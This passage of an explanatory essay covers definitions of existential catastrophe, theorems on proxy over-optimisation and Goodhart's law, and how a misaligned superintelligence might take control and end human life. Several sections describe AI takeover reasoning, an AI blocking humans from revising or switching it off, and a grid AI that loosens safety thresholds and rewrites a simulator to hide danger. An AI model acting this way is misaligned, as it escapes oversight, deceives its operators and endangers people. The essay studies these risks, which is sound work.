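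None of the four steps mentions anyone dying. If the comfortable world in the earlier numerical example is permanent, it meets the definition of existential catastrophe almost as fully as an empty universe does. The term is misleading because, in ordinary English, a catastrophe has victims, as earthquakes and famines do, and "existential" suggests that somebody's existence is at stake.

The term "existential catastrophe" can mislead even when everyone uses it honestly. One person may prove a conclusion about existential catastrophe in the technical sense of lost potential, and another may take it in the ordinary sense and conclude that AI will probably kill their children. That conclusion may be true, but it needs an argument about what the AI would do to people. The same ambiguity affects surveys that ask experts about existential catastrophe.

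Greaves has some sympathy with people who think "existential" is the wrong word for catastrophes that need not kill anyone. She keeps the word for continuity with earlier work, and suggests that it might refer to the existence of a flourishing future.

### How much must be lost, and compared with what?

Greaves concludes that "potential" only makes sense as expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. She rejects reading it as the value of the best future that is still possible, using the example of a global dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the dictators took power, because people might still overthrow them and achieve it. On this reading, humanity has lost no potential, although its prospects are clearly much worse.

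She then uses extinction to decide how large the loss must be. An event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(event) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

Here E(before) is the expected value of the future before the event, E(event) is its expected value if the event happens, and E(extinction) is its expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The fraction α sets how close to extinction the loss must come. Greaves suggests 90 percent but says that 50 percent would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague. Ord also leaves his threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone and very little remain.

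The fragility argument relies on comparing a future with the best attainable one, but Greaves's definition uses what people could have expected without the event as the baseline. If humanity was likely to waste most of its potential anyway, a takeover destroys much less value than a comparison with the best attainable future suggests.

The comfortable world, for example, is worth 8 × 10¹⁰ units, and extinction is worth zero. The table shows how the verdict changes with the expected value of the future before the takeover.

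| Expected value before the takeover | Loss as a share of the loss from extinction | Catastrophe if α is 50%? | Catastrophe if α is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ units (a 1% chance of the best future, otherwise nothing) | More than 99.9999% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10¹¹ units | 60% | Yes | No |
| 10¹¹ units | 20% | No | No |

In every row, the people alive at the time are ten times better off than people are today. Whether they have lived through an existential catastrophe depends entirely on what else might have happened. In the top row, a 1 percent chance of an astronomically good future is enough for the outcome to count as an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

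Greaves's yardstick assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad. Some people disagree because they care much more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness, and others because they think humans do so much harm to animals that early extinction would be good. If they are right, an event "nearly as bad as extinction" might not be bad at all. Greaves points out that these people might still want a word for something like a permanent global tyranny, but they would need to define it differently.

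Greaves also asks whether the loss has to be permanent. In one of her examples, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century and tortures them all their lives, but by 2200 the sadist and the victims are dead and the world has returned to normal. This could lose as much expected value as extinction would. If the definition requires permanence, however, it isn't an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it might be reasonable to exclude the case because nothing like it is a realistic concern, but the definition would then leave out an almost unimaginable harm to real people.

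Another example shows the difference between causing a catastrophe and finding out about one. In it, a dictatorship uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else goes on hoping. If people later discover the truth, their expectations collapse, but the discovery does no damage. Greaves prefers a definition on which the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, so people can live through an existential catastrophe without knowing it.

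A sharp threshold would be less of a problem if nearly all futures were either close to the best or close to worthless. Bostrom treats outcomes this way in his rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* disputes that futures fall into these two groups. Its example is an immortal dictator who learns what is morally valuable and doesn't care, or who avoids good moral arguments. Survival under such a dictator would not guarantee a near-best future. If futures are spread across the whole range of value, any cut-off will separate some that are almost equally good.

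### Is it a disaster to stay as we are?

Critics object that these definitions count ordinary human life as a catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* describes a "techno-utopian approach" which holds that failing to fully realise the potential value of a technologically advanced future would be an existential catastrophe. Writing in Salon in 2023, the philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority), attacked the vision behind the definition. Torres asks readers to imagine a "techno-utopian paradise" with a new species of genetically engineered posthumans who never die of old age and may have their brains connected to the internet. If potential means a future like that, people who carry on living as they do now have failed to reach it.

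The word "fully" is too strong, because Bostrom and Ord both require the loss of most of humanity's potential. But the rest of the complaint is fair. Ord says that locking in the current state could qualify, and Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out certain changes to human biology may be an existential catastrophe. His 2002 list of crunches includes the possibility that the technology for a posthuman world is too difficult to develop. Calling this lost potential is odd, because humanity would never have had the means to achieve it. The later definition avoids this problem, since technological maturity means getting close to what is feasible.

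A defender can reply that staying as we are is harmless as long as people can change their minds. Greaves observes that never settling space isn't naturally an event, so it need not be a catastrophe, although an event that made settlement much less likely could be one. This reply answers the objection for Ord, who is concerned with futures that humanity can't escape. It works less well for Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation, which, read literally, includes a civilisation that could reach technological maturity but freely decides, century after century, not to.

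*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. It says that Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that global disasters causing mass suffering don't qualify if humanity survives them. Bostrom does class a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as endurable for humanity, though he calls such events extremely horrible and says they could be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. His definition can therefore include a comfortable plateau but exclude a war that kills a hundred million people.

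Defenders keep the broad definition because they think an irreversible loss matters whatever form it takes. A definition limited to extinction would leave out a nuclear war whose survivors lived at subsistence level forever, and a totalitarian regime that kept most future people in misery. Such a definition would also include some changes that hardly seem disastrous. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres imagines humans evolving over millions of years into a wiser and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but it is hard to see why that would be tragic.

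Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second war ends human history. Bostrom calculates that at least 10¹⁶ more human lives are possible if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time.

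Parfit's example strongly supports caring about the future, but both of his wars kill nearly everyone alive, so it doesn't show that a comfortable future with little potential is about as bad as a war that kills everyone. Many people would reject that conclusion, which follows if one adds up the value of all possible lives, as Bostrom does for simplicity.

Bostrom has another argument that doesn't depend on any particular utopia. He says people may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so they should preserve their ability to learn more and steer the future accordingly. Someone who finds posthumans unappealing could still accept this argument and object to an AI that permanently removed the choice.

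None of these reasons requires a single term for such different losses. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends that people who mean extinction should say "extinction". That would help, though even extinction doesn't have to involve killing anyone. A species can die out over several centuries because each generation has too few children, and everyone alive when the decline began could live a long, happy life.

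## When optimising an incomplete goal leaves people worse off than at the start

A definition based on lost potential compares the future with what humanity could have had. To find out whether a misaligned AI would make people worse off than they are now, one has to compare the future with the present. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, an AI that pursues an incomplete proxy will eventually push human welfare below its level when the AI began. One of those conditions concerns how far the goods omitted from the proxy can fall, and changing these lower limits alone can turn a large improvement into a disaster.

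### A robot with an incomplete list

In the model, a human wants to improve the world but can act only through a powerful robot. The human cares about L attributes of the world, such as health, safety and leisure. Each possible state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The human's utility, U(s), goes up whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

The model represents limited resources with a cost function C, which also goes up with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so once the robot has used all the available resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

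The human can't describe everything they care about, so the robot's proxy includes only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world bit by bit from its initial state until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising the proxy forever if it has none. The basic model assumes nothing else about the robot's route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so they include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the system optimises. Overall utility rises at first, but soon levels off and then falls below its starting level because the system keeps taking resources away from diversity and well-being. Utility also ends up below its starting level with any other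 pair of attributes in the proxy. These results come from a calculation with invented numbers.

### What the two theorems establish

Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose instead that leisure is missing from the proxy and ends above its floor. The robot could then lower leisure slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the optimisation had not converged.

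If the best attainable state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor, the robot's final state must be worse than the best. But it might still be much better than the initial state, so this doesn't yet mean that anyone is worse off than at the start.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the robot does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "u-costly" if it is guaranteed to bring utility down to some level u or lower in the long run. They consider the set of states

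{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u },

which contains everything that is affordable and at least as good as u. If this set is compact for every u, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, optimisation is u-costly as long as an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The converse also holds: if the set is not compact for every u, the guarantee fails.

A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. In this model, compactness roughly means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible with the available resources or worse than u. This tends to be true when people benefit less and less from each extra unit of a good, or when each extra unit takes more resources than the last.

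In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example where compactness fails. There are two goods, x and y, whose total can't exceed 5, and utility is x + 2y. Swapping a unit of x for a unit of y always adds 1 to utility. A robot that maximises only y will therefore also maximise utility, even though its proxy omits x and its optimisation is extreme.

Because u can be any number, it can be the utility of the initial state. Theorem 2 then gives the conditions under which people will end up no better off than they were at the start, and a slightly lower u gives the conditions under which they will end up strictly worse off. If the initial state represents the world today, this is a loss relative to the present. But the theorem doesn't show that floors are low enough for this to happen.

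### A worked example

Suppose people care about income, housing, friendship and leisure, and utility is the sum of the four scores:

U = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄.

The resource constraint is

exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) ≤ 4.

A score of 0 takes 1 unit of resources, and each further point takes about 2.7 times as many resources as the one before. At the start, income and housing are at −1 and friendship and leisure are at 0, so utility is −2. The zero point is arbitrary, so a negative score doesn't mean life is not worth living. In the best attainable state, all four scores are 0, so utility is 0.

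An AI's proxy is the sum of income and housing. The initial state uses only about 2.74 of the 4 units of resources, and suppose the AI begins with the ones that are idle. It raises income and housing to 0 without touching friendship or leisure, which brings the world to its best attainable state. A person would stop there. But the proxy can still go higher, so the AI takes resources from friendship and leisure until both are at their floor, b. It gets the highest proxy score by splitting the remaining resources equally between income and housing, each of which ends at ln(2 − exp(b)). The final utility is therefore

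U = 2b + 2 ln(2 − exp(b)).

With a floor of −0.5, income and housing end at 0.33 each, and utility is 0.66 − 1, or about −0.34. With a floor of −10, income and housing end at 0.69 each, and utility is 1.39 − 20, or about −18.6. The table adds some floors in between. (Income and housing have floors too, but the AI never pushes them down that far.)

| Floor for friendship and leisure | Final income and housing, each | Final utility | Change from the start (−2) | Shortfall from the best (0) |
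|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | −0.34 | Gain of 1.66 | 0.34 |
| −1 | 0.49 | −1.02 | Gain of 0.98 | 1.02 |
| About −1.59 | 0.59 | −2 | None | 2 |
| −2 | 0.62 | −2.75 | Loss of 0.75 | 2.75 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −18.61 | Loss of 16.61 | 18.61 |

Every row shows a shortfall, but people end up worse off than at the start only if the floor is below about −1.59. The proxy, the resources and the initial state are the same in every row, so whether the shortfall is also a harm depends only on the floor.

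The bottom two rows show why extreme optimisation is so destructive when floors are low. When the floor drops from −2 to −10, the AI takes 8 more points each from friendship and leisure to add 0.07 points each to income and housing. It makes this trade because its proxy doesn't measure friendship or leisure.

A low floor for just one omitted good would be enough. If leisure fell below about −2.82, no arrangement of the other three goods could bring utility back up to −2. This follows from compactness, because resources are too limited for gains in the other goods to make up for an unlimited loss in one.

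### Floors, starting points and particular people

Neth objects that Theorem 2 is weaker than it sounds, because lower bounds on the goods may prevent the harm. His example has two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below 0. Utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An AI that maximises only happiness ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. Utility therefore rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both goods started at 2, but falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both started at 3.

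The same AI with the same floors can help people who start out badly off and harm people who start out well off. In the income and housing example, a society already at the best attainable state would end up worse off with any floor below 0.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. Many people think there is a limit to how bad things can get, so they can't use Theorem 2 as it stands. But an AI can still leave people worse off than at the start under such a function. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + exp(−U)), where U is the sum of the four scores in the worked example. This function ranks states exactly as U does, but its values lie between 0 and 1. The initial state is worth 0.12, and the final state is worth 0.42 with a floor of −0.5 and less than one hundred-millionth with a floor of −10. Although the theorem no longer applies, people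 still end up worse off, but only with the lower floor.

Neth points out that attributes can also represent the well-being of particular people. The four scores in the worked example could belong to Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, with Chloe and Dev left out of the proxy. With a floor of −0.5, total utility rises by 1.66, but Chloe and Dev each fall from 0 to −0.5. Anyone who looked only at the total would miss this harm, as in the earlier example of a takeover that kills 4 billion people.

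The model also takes the floors as given. Whether human health could really fall as far as death depends on what an AI would do to people and their environment.

### Proxies that mention everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that including everything people value in the proxy isn't always enough to avoid the problem, because the proxy can still give those things the wrong weights. They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget, with a goal that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the goal gives too much weight to the number of meals, the AI may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

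The theorem assumes that the attributes can't rise or fall without limit. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise unless another falls. If some efficient state has a utility of η or less, then there is a proxy that rises with every attribute, yet optimising it drives utility to η or below. If no efficient state is that bad, no such proxy exists.

In the worked example with a floor of −10, the AI's final state is efficient, so a proxy that includes friendship and leisure could lead to the same utility of −18.6. If the proxy were a weighted sum, this would require counting income and housing about 44,000 times as heavily as friendship and leisure. Counting them twice as heavily would lead to a utility of about −0.24, which is close to the best. People would end up worse off than at the start only once the ratio reached nearly nine. In this example, including friendship and leisure with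 roughly the right weights protects people well, but omitting them does not.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. They describe an AI that controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value these settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The AI assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the last at 1, so it causes the crash. Four settings would be easy to check, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches.

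Cross and colleagues prove that something similar can happen in a world that varies continuously, like the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. No matter how rarely a test allows the AI to disagree with people by more than a set tolerance, some proxy will pass the test and still give its top score to the worst possible state. The disagreement can be confined to a tiny region around that state. They stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and say their construction isn't particularly natural.

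They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimising it without limit is certain to take expected human value to η or below, where η can be any level short of the best. In the worked example, a proxy that reliably took people from −2 to −0.34 would be η-catastrophic for η = −0.34, even though everyone might be grateful for the change. The term implies that people end up worse off than at the start only if η is below the utility of the initial state.

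A small mistake in a goal can also leave people worse off than at the start, even if the goal omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who eats vegetables for her health though she may dislike the taste. An AI that learns from her choices might conclude that she wants vegetables for their own sake.

One model has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant means to an end worth −1, and the end itself, worth a large amount. An agent must pass through the unpleasant state to reach the end, and then it returns to the ordinary state. If the end is worth 20 and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average, an agent that correctly pursues the end earns about 0.19 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting. If a proxy values the unpleasant state at +1 instead of −1, staying there earns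 1 proxy point per step, while the correct behaviour earns about 0.21, so the agent stays there forever. By human standards it earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result and worse than doing nothing. This severe outcome depends on an environment where the good state is hard to revisit and the bad state is easy to remain in.

### Useless and harmful over-optimisation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask what happens when someone uses a flawed measure to choose among many options. Each option's measured score, M, is its true value, G, plus an error, ξ:

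M = G + ξ.

The chooser keeps only the options with the highest measured scores and becomes increasingly selective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two ways this can go wrong. Under "weak" Goodhart's law, further selection eventually becomes useless because the measure M keeps rising but the goal G does not. Under "strong" Goodhart's law, further selection becomes harmful because, among the top-scoring options, a higher M tends to go with a lower G.

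Which version applies depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Height has thin tails because nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has heavy tails because some people are thousands of times richer than average. If errors are distributed like height, an option with an extremely high measured score probably has a high true value too, but if they are distributed like wealth, the score probably reflects an enormous error.

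| True value | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection on true value | Does it end below the average of all options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Normal distribution (thin tails) | Keeps rising, although its correlation with the measure slowly fades | No |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential distribution | Rises, then levels off | No |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tails) | Rises, then falls back to the average | No |
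| No lower limit | Heaviest tails for the worst options | Eventually falls without limit | Yes |

When errors follow a power law, selecting by measured score can favour worse options. Suppose the pass mark is 10 and true values lie between 0 and 1. Every option that passes needs a large error in its favour, and an option worth 0 needs a slightly larger one than an option worth 1. With a power law, the larger the error an option needs, the further its actual error tends to exceed that minimum. Under one of the power laws that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, passing options worth 0 therefore have a higher average measured score than passing options worth 1, at about 16.7 compared with 16.

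Strongly optimising even a very accurate measure may be unsafe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors have heavy tails and the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, selecting a smaller group than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

"Harmful" in their sense means that more optimisation makes things worse than less optimisation would have. In the power-law case with true values between 0 and 1, the expected value rises above the average of 0.5 and then falls back towards it. The chooser loses the gains but ends up no worse off than if they had picked an option at random. The unlimited loss in the table's last row can occur only if the error depends on the true value, with the worst options most likely to be hugely overestimated.

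El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Among 100,000 versions, the one that scored highest on the designers' measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 by the true standard. The best version by the true standard scored 56,539. The designers' measure and the true standard had a correlation of 0.8. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

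### Experiments on language models

Researchers have also measured over-optimisation in language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judgement. Neth cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained with a simplified reward model and found over-optimisation curves like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. Cross and colleagues say the same work, done on GPT-3 models, measured how regret grows because of Goodhart's law.

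In these curves, the true score rises and then falls, but it may still end above the starting model's score. In the worked example, utility can go from −2 up to 0 and then down to either −0.34 or −18.6, depending on the floor. Both are over-optimisation, but only the second leaves people worse off than at the start. Regret measures the distance from the best result, so it doesn't show whether people end up worse off than they began. Using such an experiment as evidence of harm relative to the present baseline requires comparing the final score with the score before training.

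### What counts as the unoptimised level?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang compare optimisation with a random choice among the options. Whether a random choice resembles the present depends on the options. If they are scientific papers, it gives an ordinary paper. But if they are all the ways to arrange the matter on Earth, the result almost certainly contains no living people. Then even "useless" over-optimisation, which does only as well as the average option, would be far worse than life today.

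In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a humanoid robot that moves its joints at random. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call the best expected result of acting without any information "contemporary value", which they think of as the value of the designer's starting point before any AI is deployed. They call the best expected result of skilfully pursuing an uninformed goal "primordial value", and assume that it is much lower than contemporary value.

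They set the threshold for catastrophe somewhere between these two levels. Under this definition, unlike those Bostrom and Ord use, a result better than the starting point is never catastrophic. Their example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the AI does nothing, the company still has its grid and its human managers. If the AI tries to minimise the number of recorded outages, it may loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator that would have revealed the danger. The company then risks a blackout much worse than the outages it started with.

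Marklund and colleagues argue that a proxy goal for a highly capable AI would need a prohibitive amount of information about human preferences to avoid catastrophe. They prove a lower bound on this information, which is the product of one factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer and another that grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. The second factor matters because the AI may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

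The bound isn't always large. Suppose catastrophe means scoring below 0.5, a skilled AI with an uninformed goal scores about 0.01, and the chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome is one in a million. The bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues get far larger figures by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

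Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, although people can usually guess that two similar outcomes are about equally good. They extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the amount of information needed would probably still be prohibitive. The extension still assumes that the value of one cluster gives no information about the value of any other.

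### Remedies that keep people above the start

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the robot could leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any increase in a suitably chosen proxy would then increase utility. In the worked example, the robot would raise income and housing to 0 and then have to stop, because it couldn't take resources from friendship or leisure. This is the best attainable state only because friendship and leisure were already at their ideal levels. If they had started at −1, the robot would have raised utility from −4 to −1.02 and then stopped, well short of 0. It is also hard to build a robot that avoids affecting the many things nobody has told it about.

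Alternatively, the human could check on the robot at regular intervals and either revise the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of leisure for a tiny gain in income before the human could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps it raise the proxy. The human puts into the proxy the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, a ratio they call "sensitivity":

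sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the worked example, each sensitivity equals exp(−sᵢ). At the start it is about 2.7 for income and housing and 1 for friendship and leisure, so the original proxy was a good choice then. Once income and housing reach 0, all four sensitivities are equal, and the human should halt the robot. The proxy did harm in the earlier calculation because nobody changed it when circumstances changed.

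As long as the robot moves slowly compared with the human's checks, each step makes people better off. But this guarantee can end early. Suppose the proxy can mention only two attributes, and income, housing and friendship are all at −1 while leisure is at about 1.06. This uses all the resources, and utility is about −1.94. Utility is equally sensitive to the three neglected goods, so whichever two of them the human includes in the proxy, the robot might take resources from the third instead of from leisure. The method therefore can't guarantee any improvement, even though a better allocation could raise utility by nearly 2 points.

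Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that neither remedy alone guarantees how much people will gain. Each protects the present baseline but may leave a large shortfall. If the two are combined, so that the human keeps updating a proxy made up of the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves all other attributes unchanged, the world converges to the best attainable state. In the last example, the robot would move resources from leisure to the neglected goods until all four were equal. But the combination needs the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

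Another approach is to limit how hard the AI optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law": under mild conditions, no matter how little information about human preferences a proxy can contain, there is some proxy that will produce a better result than the starting point if it is optimised by some limited amount. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during further training, or stop the training early. But the theorem doesn't specify the right amount of optimisation, and a limit that prevents harm may also prevent some of the benefits the AI was built to provide.

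Repeated checks also require that the robot not interfere with the human's ability to change its proxy or turn it off. After an AI takeover, people could no longer count on being able to do either, and Theorem 1 would again apply to the goods the proxy omits.

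## How an indifferent superintelligence could end human life

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an AI that optimises hard enough pushes every good its goal omits down to its floor. For human life the floor is death, but the model contains nothing about how an AI would bring people to that point. An argument that a misaligned AI would kill people therefore needs premises about the AI's power, its reasons for acting and its attitude to human survival:

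1. The AI gains decisive power, so that nobody can stop it from doing what it wants.
2. Its goals give it a reason to use Earth's matter and energy on a huge scale, or to remove anyone who might interfere.
3. It gives human survival no weight, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
4. Therefore, it will do things that kill people, and it will not hold back to protect them.

None of these premises follows from the fragility of value. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would presumably object to killing people, since almost all humans do. An AI that gives human survival no weight lacks a value much more basic than boredom.

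The argument that an indifferent superintelligence could end human life doesn't depend on human value being fragile. Someone might believe that most AIs with slightly wrong values would create a wonderful future, and still expect to die if the AI in charge were completely indifferent to people.

### Why an AI might take control

A superintelligence would normally gain decisive power through a takeover. Carlsmith argues that the basic case for expecting a takeover does not depend on fragility either, because power is useful for many different goals. He explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the world will often be more the way you want it if you control everything.

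He breaks the AI's decision down into five factors. They are how much it likes the best outcome available without a takeover, how much it values the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, its chance of success, and how much it dislikes a failed attempt. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100 points and a failed one at 0. If it has a probability p of succeeding, deducts c points for methods it dislikes, and values a future under human control at N points, it will attempt a takeover when

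p × (100 − c) > N.

An AI that is nearly satisfied with human control (N = 99) will try to take over only if its chance of success is above 99 percent, even if it has no objection to the methods. If it considers the human future almost worthless (N = 1), a chance of just over 1 percent is enough. The fragility of human value could explain why N would be so low.

The basic argument doesn't need a low N, because it assumes that a superintelligence could take over extremely easily and in many different ways. The AI could then probably find a method that involves nothing it strongly dislikes, so a slight preference for being in control would be enough to motivate a takeover.

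The wide choice of easy methods that makes a takeover likely gives little support to the prediction that people would die, because it also makes a bloodless takeover possible. Suppose the AI values leaving humans in control at 99 points and a successful takeover at 100, minus 5 if it kills people. It would rather leave humans in control than take over violently, since a violent takeover is worth at most 95 points. But if it also has a bloodless method with a 99.5 percent chance of success, it will use that one. The prediction that people would die also requires that the AI doesn't mind killing, or that peaceful methods are much less reliable.

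Carlsmith thinks the fragility of human value is most directly relevant to what an AI does after taking over, though it may also help explain why a takeover would be violent or illegal. People could survive the takeover and then die from what the AI did next.

### Heat from industry

An AI could kill people without targeting them. Almost all the energy industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If industry grew large enough, it would make the planet too hot for people.

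Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere with a power of about 1,360 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts it over a disc of about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ square metres and, according to NASA Earth Observatory, absorbs 71 percent of it. That comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the planet has to radiate the same amount to keep a steady temperature. The balance is

P = 4πR² × σT⁴,

where P is the power absorbed, R is Earth's radius, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴) and T is the planet's radiating temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. With sunlight alone, T is about 255 K, or −18 °C. If industry released as much heat again, the planet would have to radiate twice as much power. Because power depends on the fourth power of temperature, T would go up by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, to about 303 K.

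That is 30 °C, but it is the planet's radiating temperature, as seen from space. The ground is warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat, and it currently averages about 288 K, or 15 °C. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple climate model in which waste heat multiplies the surface temperature by the same factor as the radiating temperature. Doubling the planet's heat in this model would raise the average surface temperature to about 342 K, or 69 °C.

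Industry is far below this level today. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average power of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much power from sunlight. Energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to match that.

People would be in danger sooner. Balbi and Lingam take several danger levels from earlier research on heat stress, ecology and climate, and their formula gives the amount of industrial heat needed to reach each one.

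| Rise in average surface temperature | Industrial heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's energy use | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 9% | 9 | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 12 K | 18% | 10 | Large parts of Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 42 K | 72% | 12 | Earth begins to lose its water |
| 54 K | 100% | Between 12 and 13 | Average surface temperature of 69 °C |

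These temperatures are rough because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as extra water vapour from warmer oceans. Balbi and Lingam expect it to underestimate the warming. But even a large error would change the number of doublings only slightly. If only half of the energy ended up as heat, industry would need one more doubling to reach each level.

Energy supply grew by 1.7 percent in 2025, and at that rate ten doublings would take about 400 years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If energy use kept pace with output, ten doublings would then take about a decade. That estimate extrapolates far beyond present-day factories, and shortages of materials or suitable sites might slow growth well before the tenth doubling. Davidson and Hadshar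 (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, expect AI's intellectual abilities to rise rapidly before this kind of industrial growth begins, and expect the industrial growth to be slower. If so, an AI might be far more capable than people for some time before its factories threatened the climate.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year. They base that rate on the recent growth of AI's electricity demand, but AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. They acknowledge that expensive power, more efficient computing or a shortage of training data could slow that growth. Their calculation starts from Earth's radiating temperature of about 255 K. Starting from the actual surface temperature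 would shorten the time to boiling by about five years, or one doubling of energy use.

The source of the energy also matters. Fusion, nuclear fission and fossil fuels all release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Fuel would not be the limit, since the deuterium in seawater, as estimated by Nachtrieb and Smith, could supply enough fusion energy to match the sunlight Earth absorbs for about four million years. Solar panels on the ground add less heat because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, leaving no farmland, they would also absorb the 30 percent of sunlight that Earth now reflects, and Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a temperature rise of about 27 K.

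An AI could avoid this by moving its industry into space, where waste heat would not warm Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith describe companies that already plan to put data centres in orbit, and they call collecting solar power in space the obvious next step. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.) So the heat calculation shows that ordinary industrial growth would kill people if it continued for long enough on Earth's surface, even if nobody wanted them dead, but it doesn't predict that an AI would overheat the planet.

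### Sunlight and living things as fuel

Industry in space could still be deadly. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that the sun contains a great deal of energy and that an AI might surround it with a Dyson sphere, a vast array of collectors, to capture its light. Earth would then freeze. The radioactive heat from Earth's interior, which Balbi and Lingam put at 0.074 watts per square metre, could keep the planet at only about 34 K.

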